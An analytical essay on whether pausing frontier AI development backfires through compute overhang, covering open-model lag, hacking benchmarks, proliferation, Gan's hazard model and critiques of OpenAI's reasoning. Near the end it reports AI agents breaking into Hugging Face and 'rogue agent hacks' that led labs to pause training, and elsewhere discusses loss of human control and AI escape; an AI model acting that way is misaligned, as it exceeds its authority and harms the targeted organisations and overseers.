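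Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had replaced it. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025, so the lag has shown no obvious trend.

Measuring only on release days makes open models look better than they are for most of the year. Epoch AI instead compared the best open model with the frontier on every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model's score must be strictly higher.

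Open models may lag closed ones by even more than six months. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of roughly 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete, and finds that this length is doubling faster for open models than for closed ones.

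General scores can hide large differences in the skills that matter for safety. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. But it scored 32.2% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The test was part of the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), conducted jointly by the British and American government institutes.

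This gap closed quickly. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Next Web reported that this cut its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. A developer trying to make an open model safer can therefore weaken a dangerous skill and still release a model far better at it than any that people could download three months earlier.

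AISI had estimated from its own tests in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The strongest open model then, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed ones had made in April 2026.

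AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks with stronger security than before. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months later, so the lag for open-weight models was roughly unchanged. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate, from October, of six to seven months.

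Home computers reach the same performance later. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro needs nearly fifty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card, so people at home run much smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Whether defenders have enough time

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's account of the report, attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and the centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is fairly direct evidence that more people can do harm when capable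 models become cheap to run. It also shows that keeping weights private does not stop every criminal from using a model.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to stop capabilities from spreading is mostly the wrong response. After a developer first reaches a dangerous capability, it usually takes time to become cheap and widespread. She calls this period an adaptation buffer and thinks society should use it to strengthen its defences. AISI similarly treats the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models.

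How much they can do in four to seven months depends on the threat. A company can find and repair many flaws in its own software in that time. But repairs have to reach users, and publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

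Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

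Defence is probably harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. They suggest defences such as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but governments could hardly set these up worldwide within a few months.

Toner's reply makes proliferation less frightening, but it doesn't clearly favour a halt. In the example with the $3 billion system, a halt would eliminate the two-year period when only a few actors can build it. Defenders would have two extra years to prepare, but for a system that nobody had been able to study. That hardly matters for DNA screening, because everyone already knows what needs screening, but it matters more for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

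### What it costs to run a copy

Having the weights isn't enough if the model is expensive to use. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), when developers were getting more out of their models by letting them compute for longer on each problem. If capability depends increasingly on the compute used to run a model, open or stolen weights become less important, because whoever has them must still pay for that compute.

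For hacking, these costs are low. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated networks, processing 100 million tokens (pieces of text), cost about $85 at list prices with two Claude models from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was noticeably weaker on them, so the cheapest attempt was not the best value for every attacker. Still, costs like these would not stop a criminal who expects to earn thousands of dollars from a successful attack.

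Ord's point is stronger for threats that require many copies. Suppose an AI that can do the work of a good researcher costs $10 an hour to run. Running one copy around the clock costs about $88,000 a year, which a small company could afford, but running ten thousand costs $876 million a year. A small group with stolen weights could get expert help with a weapon, but it couldn't build an automated laboratory to rival those of the frontier developers.

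A long delay would weaken this protection. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, the same computation would cost about 3.3 times less after three years, even if nobody found a more efficient way to run the model. Ten thousand copies would then cost about $265 million, which many more companies and most governments could pay.

### A lead in chips or a lead in months

The same reasoning applies to rival states. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, Parrack (2026) concludes that the United States could safely run frontier research below full speed while it continued to put existing AI to use, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute. A research lead of a few months matters less, since China could quickly erase much of it by stealing weights, copying algorithmic secrets or distilling American models.

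More compute also speeds up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, making its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American developer could therefore match the Chinese pace with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China. If China used half its compute for research and a single American effort matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else (8.5 against 0.5, where China's total is 1). If four American laboratories each matched it, the ratio would fall to 14. Parrack argues that there could then be several AI defenders for each AI attacker.

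The exact ratio is uncertain. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 article by Dan Wang, puts the American advantage in compute at about seven to one and the lead in models at six to nine months. That lead is longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Raschka compares only publicly available models. A ratio of seven to one would support most of Parrack's argument as well as nine to one does. A failure of American controls on chip exports would be a more serious problem for the argument, and Parrack considers that objection, along with the possibility that China pools its compute while American companies can't.

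If Parrack is right, counting capable developers exaggerates the danger from proliferation. Twenty developers might be able to train the same system at the end of a halt, but the richest few could still run far more copies of it. That advantage would restrain a rival that wants to win an economic or military contest. It would do much less against someone who only wants to cause damage, because one successful attack may be enough and the attacker chooses the target. Having nine defenders for every attacker also does little to protect a hospital that has none of those defenders, or Firefox users who haven't yet received their update.

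### Time and copying

Dangerous systems spread partly because time passes and partly because the frontier advances. As time passes, chips get cheaper and researchers in different places find the same methods. When the frontier advances, developers release the weights of some stronger models, spies steal the weights of others, and rivals train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. A halt to frontier training does little to stop chips from getting cheaper, but it stops the supply of stronger models to copy.

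In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite this as a reason to slow American companies even without an agreement with China. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. How long a rival would need to catch up is a separate question that affects how to design a delay.

Under the worldwide three-year halt from January 2027, open-weight developers would probably reach the level of the frozen frontier within about a year, if the rules let them train models that strong. After that they would have nothing better to imitate. The best downloadable model in January 2030 would be roughly as capable as the best model of January 2027, though cheaper to run and perhaps small enough for a home computer. Without a halt, and with a lag of four to ten months, it would match the frontier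 of some time in 2029. The halt therefore greatly reduces what people without their own training runs can do while it lasts.

Once the halt ends, copying resumes, and there may be more developers to copy from. Suppose each developer who builds the $3 billion system has an independent 5% chance per year of publishing the weights or losing them to a thief. The chance that at least one copy gets out within a year is about 14% with three developers and about 64% with twenty (1 − 0.95²⁰). One leak is enough to let everyone who can afford the running costs use the system, so the number of developers who can train it also affects how many people can run it.

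The 5% could fall, however. Parrack, citing a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, says that frontier laboratories are not on track to protect their weights from a hostile state and would probably need help to do so. If developers used the three years to cut their yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 0.5% each, twenty of them would together have about a 10% chance of a leak in a year, less than three developers had at 5% each. All twenty would have to improve, including companies that had never trained a frontier model.

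## Weighing the jump against the time gained

The last two premises of the argument against delay are that a jump and extra actors both add danger, and that this danger exceeds the value of the time gained. In *Cruxes for overhang*, written for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman isolates the danger of the jump by asking how much better it would be for AI to make two years' worth of progress over two years than to make none for two years and then all of it at once.

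Both worlds have the same systems at the end of the second year, so neither has gained any calendar time. With steady progress, researchers and governments can learn from a series of increasingly strong models. But the jump avoids up to two years of harm from those intermediate systems, so it isn't obviously worse overall.

Stein-Perlman doesn't estimate the difference. He thinks it depends on how much powerful models help alignment research, whether gradual progress improves developers' attitudes and governments' responses, and whether weaker AI causes social problems that people need time to adapt to. It also matters whether developers stop training models or only stop releasing them. Researchers can learn from a strong model that its developer shares only with them, whereas society adapts mostly by using AI. A halt to releases alone would therefore hinder alignment research fairly little,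 but the public could still face a jump when the halt ended.

The risk a jump adds also depends on how likely the jump is. If a limit on training lasts and nobody can evade it, the amount of compute developers could have used doesn't matter. But a limit can end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a rival. If a jump would add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and has a 30% chance of happening, it adds 3 points to the expected risk.

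### Running a model and advancing to a stronger one

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to quantify this comparison. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a frontier developer's progress from the first AI that fully automates software engineering, somewhat before AGI, to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

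These inputs are judgments that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *How to pace the US frontier*. Other people estimate much lower risks. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher says 5% to 10%.

Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and

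*chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)*

so a 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan divides this into two parts. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model in use. Every month, the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability increases, and in Gan's model it doesn't depend on how quickly. At full speed, each kind contributes half of the total, or 0.693. Both rise steeply with capability, and three-quarters of the danger comes after month 15.

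On these definitions, Stein-Perlman's jump is safer than steady progress if nobody would have learned anything from the steady progress. The step hazard is the same either way, and the jump shortens the time that intermediate models are in use.

### A pause in which safety research achieves nothing

Suppose the developer stops all capability research for 12 months at the start of takeoff, while its compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. The developer skips the research it would have done in the first year and has to make it up later, but with greater capacity. For this pause, Gan's catch-up formula becomes

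*2^(t_p/12) = 2^(t_0/12) + 1*

where t_0 is the month in which the developer would have reached a given level of capability without the pause, and t_p is the month in which it does so with the pause. The 1 represents the skipped research. Without the pause, takeoff ends in month 18. Since 2^(18/12) is 2.83, the right-hand side is 3.83, and t_p is 12 × log₂ 3.83, or 23.2.

Takeoff therefore ends in month 23.2, instead of month 30 if the developer had resumed at its old pace. The period after the pause lasts 11.2 months instead of 18. At each level of capability, the developer moves 1 + 2^(−t_0/12) times as fast as it would have without the pause. This ratio is 2 at first and 1.35 at the end.

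During the pause, the developer keeps its first model in use. That model's hazard is only 0.00235 a month, which adds 0.028 over the year. Afterwards, the developer spends less time with each of the stronger models, which saves 0.201. The step hazard doesn't change. The cumulative hazard therefore falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything about safety. The pause helps because it replaces time with dangerous models by time with a fairly safe one. (If the risk at full speed were 10%, the same calculation would lower it to about 8.8%.)

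A later pause can raise the risk instead. By month 15, the current model is about 22 times as dangerous to keep in use as the first one. A year-long pause starting then adds about 0.62 to the cumulative hazard and removes only about 0.25, so the chance of catastrophe rises by 7.7 percentage points. The two amounts are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8. If takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, they are equal for a pause that begins at month 30, and a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 percentage points.

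The result also depends on state hazard rising with capability. If every model were equally dangerous to have in use, even an early pause would add danger, because takeoff would last 23.2 months instead of 18. Pacing has a similar problem. Gan considers a developer that cuts the share of its compute going to capability research from 50% to 7.7%, so that takeoff ends in month 30 without a pause. This developer spends longer with every model, including the most dangerous ones, so if safety research achieves nothing, the slowdown raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

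Gan's pause probably produces a smaller jump than many real pauses would. The developer does no capability research during the pause, so better algorithms don't pile up, whereas researchers could keep improving methods on small models in the three-year halt from January 2027. But faster compute growth pushes towards a larger jump, and Gan's developer quadruples its compute every year, while worldwide sales of AI computing power have recently grown only 2.5-fold a year.

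### If danger rises faster than speed

Gan assumes that the step hazard per month is proportional to speed. A developer that moves twice as fast faces twice the danger each month, but for half as many months, so a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about overhang usually disagree, because a developer in a hurry may build several models before noticing a flaw they all share. Gan accepts that catch-up could add risk if doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly danger.

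The calculation is easy to redo with the step hazard rising as the square of speed. At double speed, each month is four times as dangerous and the developer needs half as many months, so each gain in capability is twice as dangerous as before. More generally, the step hazard at each level of capability is multiplied by the speed-up there, which falls from 2 to 1.35. If danger at the original speed stays the same, the total step hazard after the pause is 0.980 instead of 0.693. The saving in state hazard is still 0.173 after subtracting the cost of waiting:

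*1.386 + 0.287 − 0.173 = 1.500*

The chance of catastrophe is now 77.7%, so the pause adds 2.7 percentage points of risk instead of removing 4.7. The pause switches between lowering and raising the risk when danger rises with roughly the 1.64th power of speed. Nobody has measured this exponent, and there is no reason to think it is exactly 1 or 2.

A longer pause makes the exponent matter much more. After a three-year pause, the skipped research in the catch-up formula is 7 (2³ − 1) instead of 1. The developer then completes takeoff in 3.6 months, moving at eight times the original speed at the start and 3.5 times at the end. If danger is proportional to speed and safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 62%, but it rises to about 95% if danger grows with the square of speed.

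The exponent may not be the same throughout takeoff. Moving quickly from one weak AI model to another probably adds little danger, because neither can do much harm. In Gan's model, the developer speeds up most just after the pause, when its AI models are weakest. If haste is dangerous mainly near the end of takeoff, the squared calculation overstates the damage from catching up. However, after a three-year pause, even the last stretch goes by very fast.

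### Using the pause for safety research

The calculations so far leave out safety research, the main reason to pause. In Gan's model, this research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard for every later AI model. When the developer devotes the usual 5% of its compute to safety research, each month removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard. Gan chose the 8.3% figure to fit another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that government-enforced safety checks could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He treats those checks as a 12-month pause.

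If the developer moves its capability researchers' compute into safety research during the pause, it learns roughly 2.16 times as fast as usual. A year at that rate removes 89% of the later hazard. The outcome after the pause depends on how the developer resumes.

The developer could put half of its compute back into capability research and, with four times as much compute now, it would catch up as before. Alternatively, it could follow what Gan calls a replay and use only an eighth of its compute for capability research. An eighth of the new total equals half of the old one, so research proceeds at its original pace. The developer keeps lowering the share to match that pace throughout takeoff, and so reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months late. It can use the rest of its compute to serve customers or do safety research, but not to speed up capabilities.

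The chance of catastrophe falls to 15% with the replay and to about 20% with catch-up. The developer that catches up has 6.8 fewer months for safety research while it builds stronger models, and losing that time raises the risk more than moving through those models quickly lowers it. The jump therefore cancels about 5 of the 60 percentage points by which the pause could have reduced the risk.

The table gives the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start. Without a pause, the chance is 75%. The right-hand column applies the squared calculation to each case.

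| How the developer uses the pause and resumes | Danger proportional to speed | Danger rising as the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research achieves nothing, then catch-up | 70% | 78% |
| Safety research achieves nothing, then replay | 76% | 76% |
| Productive safety research, then catch-up | 20% | 24% |
| Productive safety research, then replay | 15% | 15% |

A replay has a small downside if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer gives up the benefit of spending less time with dangerous models. But it also means the outcome no longer depends on how dangerous a jump would be.

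The productivity of safety research affects the figures in this table far more than the danger of speed does. But Gan inferred that productivity from a judgment that a safety regime would do a lot of good, so the low figures in the last two rows partly reflect that judgment. They can't be used to persuade someone who doubts that a year of safety research would achieve much.

One reason for doubt is that methods developed on weak models may not work on strong ones. Gan tests this by assuming that half of the knowledge is lost during takeoff. Under this assumption, a pause at the start followed by a replay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 44 percentage points instead of 60.

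Stronger models might also make safety research more productive, as people who want to slow down later often argue. Gan finds that even if they triple its productivity by the end of takeoff, the best time to pause is still the start, provided that earlier knowledge keeps its value. If productivity triples and half of that knowledge is lost, the best time moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then adds only about 3 points to the benefit. This is fairly weak support for going fast now and slowing down later, which also requires the developer to stop before its models become too dangerous to keep in use.

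Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise, before anyone knows how productive safety research is, that the hazard will never exceed about 5% a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model is 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer devotes all its compute to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months in total, so if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

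Spending a year only on safety research, then replaying with all the spare compute going to safety, can keep both promises as long as research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, and all of it in the first two.

### The cost of waiting

Even a delay that caused no jump would have a cost, because people keep dying and other disasters can happen in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the risk from AI. If p is the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when people launch it, and m is the background risk per year, it pays to keep waiting while

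*yearly fall in p / (1 − p) > m*

In other words, the chance of surviving AGI has to grow by a larger percentage each year than the background risk takes away.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

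If people can delay advanced AI while it becomes safer, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years. Longer delays make sense when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow, but not so slow that waiting barely reduces the risk. If safety progress is very rapid, a long wait is unnecessary.

He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have an AGI to study but have not yet deployed it widely. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, and then increasingly slow. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and Gan notes that he lists compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

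Bostrom's advice resembles OpenAI's, but it doesn't depend on overhang. He favours speed because people are dying and because he expects the best safety research to need an actual AGI. He also favours a later pause than Gan does, partly because they imagine different pauses. In Gan's scenario, the developer keeps its current model in use during the pause, so pausing late means a year of exposure to a dangerous model. In Bostrom's, the developer hasn't yet deployed its most dangerous system, so a late pause is much more attractive if the developer can study an AGI without letting it escape or do harm.

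Bostrom also leaves future generations out of the calculation. A critic on the online forum LessWrong worried that people would use *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's focus on existing people as the correct moral view, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers it a glaring omission to ignore future people when the future of humanity is at stake. His calculation for individuals uses a death rate of 0.75% a year, or 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. He repeats the calculation for civilisation as a whole, putting the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1% a year.

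Bostrom's figure for individuals is 2.5% a year, which is one divided by the 40 years people have left on average. The lower figure seems better for a delay of a few years, because the world's population is fairly young and most people won't die for decades.

On these numbers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades, because researchers would solve the easiest problems early. He also criticises people who would continue a pause until AI is almost certainly safe. If the remaining risk were 1% and falling by only 0.05 points a year, waiting would expose civilisation to more danger than it removed.

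If the jump after a three-year halt adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, safety work has to remove an extra 1.7 points a year to offset it, on top of the 0.1 to 1 point a year needed to offset the background risk. The total of around 2 or 3 points a year is still far below what Gan's scenario assumes, but it is no longer trivial, especially for someone who puts the initial risk at 10%.

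Carlsmith's calculation describes an ideal pause that everyone obeys and ends as soon as waiting is no longer worthwhile. For real pauses, he worries most that enforcing them worldwide would concentrate power, and that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. He also lists the danger that an overhang could harm a society that has not adapted to the accumulated AI progress.

He has another reason to prefer pauses of a few years. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a developer who evaded the rules with a tenth of the leaders' compute would match them in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, but automated AI research could speed it up. The background risk might also rise during a pause, as existing AI makes it easier to create biological weapons.

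### When the jump outweighs the time

Once the background risk is included, a delay is harmful if

*danger from the jump + danger from extra actors + background risk > reduction from safety work*

For a one-year pause at the start of Gan's takeoff, the jump alone can outweigh the time gained only if safety research is almost useless. If danger rises as the square of speed and the developer catches up as fast as it can, the pause would break even with research only about a twentieth as productive as Gan assumes. At the productivity Gan assumes, danger would have to rise with about the seventh power of speed for the jump to cancel the benefit.

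More developers could more easily cancel the benefit of a pause. Gan assumes three frontier companies. If each additional developer adds as much danger as each of those three, the chance of catastrophe with eight developers would be 45% after a pause with productive safety research followed by catch-up. The benefit would disappear at about eighteen developers. This probably overstates the danger, because many of the extra developers would eventually have reached those capabilities without a pause, and they could use published safety research. But Gan's model doesn't include rivals, so its low figures for a pause don't account for the risk from proliferation.

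The jump is also more likely to outweigh the time gained if a pause begins late, when the models already in use are dangerous. A pause that also withdraws those models avoids much of this problem. When the pause ends, stored compute does no harm if rules keep developers close to their original pace, as in the replay, but the danger returns in full if the rules collapse and everyone trains the largest model they can.

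The length of a halt may matter most. In Gan's model, a developer resumes at twice its original pace after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. Safety research would have to produce large gains every year to make up for this, and Gan assumes that it does. Bostrom and Carlsmith, more plausibly, expect progress to slow once researchers have solved the easier problems. A halt can therefore be clearly worthwhile in its first year and harmful by its fifth, if nothing else changes. The three-year halt from January 2027 could be either worthwhile or harmful. To be worthwhile, it would have to produce safety methods that still work on much stronger models, or end in a way that stops developers from using the whole backlog at once.

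## Checking whether the argument excuses speed

OpenAI argues for building AGI soon, which is also what its investors want. Since 2023 critics have said that the company chose speed for commercial reasons and found a safety argument afterwards. That wouldn't make the argument false, but parts of it depend on what OpenAI promises to do later, so readers have to decide how far to trust those promises.

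### Alexander's reading of the 2023 plan

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to *Planning for AGI and beyond* in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while selling oil as usual until then. OpenAI's plan struck him as similar, though more believable. Global warming does harm gradually, whereas AI may do very little harm until it reaches some level of capability.

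Alexander's main complaint was about lost time. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently expected superintelligence around 2043, and now expected it in 2031. Alexander thought they had overreacted somewhat. But if they were right, alignment researchers had lost twelve of their twenty years, even though the chatbots that shortened the timeline had hurt nobody.

OpenAI answered that society adapts best when companies release gradually stronger systems. Alexander replied that this supports a much slower policy, in which a company releases one system, then waits until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

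He then guessed at the unstated reasons for this pace. A careful company with a two-year lead might prefer to use that lead to slow down just before dangerous systems appear, when researchers have more to learn from the extra time. A frightening but limited accident would also be more useful five years before superintelligence than five months before.

His third guess was about compute. If researchers find the best algorithms early, further progress will depend on bigger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If they don't, an AI slightly smarter than people could find those algorithms itself and improve very quickly on existing machines. He was worried about undiscovered algorithms (a design overhang), whereas OpenAI's footnote seems to be about chips piling up.

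All of these reasons involve giving up time now to gain time later. Alexander doubted that this would work. DeepMind's early lead had not lasted, and several companies had matched OpenAI's language models within months. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had plenty to study. Companies that had raced would also have to become cautious just when their systems were most profitable. He thought OpenAI might be a normal corporation that wanted to make money and defuse criticism, though he noted that it had talked about safety since its founding in 2015. He advised thanking OpenAI for its promises and pressing for firmer ones.

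Alexander shows fairly convincingly that OpenAI's published reasons did not justify its pace. He says less against the compute argument itself, and mostly doubts whether leads last and whether companies keep their promises.

### Altman's chip plans

A year later, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out a more specific inconsistency. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in February 2024 that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), Lovely argued that this would increase the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about. He predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but even 1% of that would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

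The timing makes the inconsistency worse. A chip factory takes years to build, so if AGI arrives before it is finished, the extra chips don't bring AGI forward. They come into use during takeoff, when OpenAI wanted progress to be slow. Alexander's version of the compute argument has the same problem, because it relies on computing power growing slowly.

OpenAI has since made deals for computing power that came to as much as $1.5 trillion in 2025. In 2026 it planned to spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure through 2030, which Futurism's *Bragging Rights* describes as less than half of its original promise. The smaller plan is about a twelfth of the $7 trillion, and much of it pays for data centres full of other companies' chips. Still, orders this large give chip makers a good reason to expand. Futurism describes investors as increasingly impatient, and their impatience is a likelier reason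 for the cut than worry about overhang.

### Replies to the charge

The best reply is that chips in use are not an overhang, and in 2026 developers were using computing power roughly as fast as factories could supply it. Albergotti reported in April 2026 that frontier developers feared they had bought too little computing power (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*). The title of Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a similar change. On this view, OpenAI is following its own argument when it buys chips and uses them immediately.

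But a fast takeoff doesn't require idle chips. In the earlier example, developers crossed a 10,000-fold gap to AGI in 3.4 years, with the compute for the largest training run growing fivefold a year. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need 4.6 years. No chips sit idle in either case, but the larger supply leaves people over a year less to study steadily improving systems. More factories also mean that more chips pile up during any later halt, which makes it harder to go fast now and slow down safely later.

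OpenAI also needs chips to serve its customers, and some of its safeguards use a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run them. A cautious company could therefore want more chips too. But whatever its reason for buying them, it can later move them from serving customers to training, or use them to run AI systems that do research.

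More generally, an argument can be sound even if its author profits from it. OpenAI's finances have no bearing on how fast chips improve, or on how quickly developers could use a backlog of them.

People with nothing obvious to gain have also made the argument. Shulman and Sandberg set out the basic idea in 2010, five years before OpenAI existed. Hadshar and Lintz had no connection with the company, and Belrose went further than OpenAI did by arguing that a pause would probably backfire. Christiano is a less clear case, because he was defending his own earlier work. Lovely adds that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the board members who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, had reviewed drafts of the post that contains the argument. OpenAI therefore showed its reasoning to people who were willing to oppose its chief executive, though they may not have agreed with it.

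Among these independent thinkers, Sandberg listed slower chip development as a possible remedy, and Bostrom thought faster hardware was bad on balance. OpenAI adopted the part of the idea that favours early software but left out the case for slower chips.

### Four tests

A reader can't observe motives directly, but can ask whether someone who makes the argument also accepts its less convenient consequences.

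| Test | Someone who believes the argument would probably | Someone who mainly wants speed would probably |
|---|---|---|
| Do they also favour limits on chips? | Support slower growth in chip production, or at least not pay to speed it up | Want as many chips as possible |
| Do they say when slowing would be right, and slow then? | Name a condition in advance and act on it, even at a cost | Keep the condition vague, or change it when the time comes |
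| Do they apply the argument to rivals? | See the same benefit in a rival's early AGI, unless they give another reason not to | Call their own speed safe and a rival's speed reckless |
| Would they accept a delay without overhang? | Accept it, or explain what else is wrong with it | Look for a new objection |

A sincere person can fail any one of these tests. For example, someone might oppose limits on chips because hospitals and scientists also need chips, or because they think no government could enforce the limits. Someone who fails several tests without explaining why is more suspect.

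OpenAI's actions on chips fit poorly with a worry about overhang. The limits it suggested in 2023 would slow training but not chip production, and Altman then tried to expand production enormously. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhang, it would be good to hear so from him. If he has, the 2023 footnote loses one of its two reasons for preferring an early AGI.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

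OpenAI does better on the second test. Its 2023 promise to slow down at critical junctures was too vague to check, but its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities first published that year, was more specific. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, so it could work out further safeguards.

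OpenAI faced this situation in 2026. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company suspended some of its research. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

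On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. Anthropic said at the time that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. But two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks.

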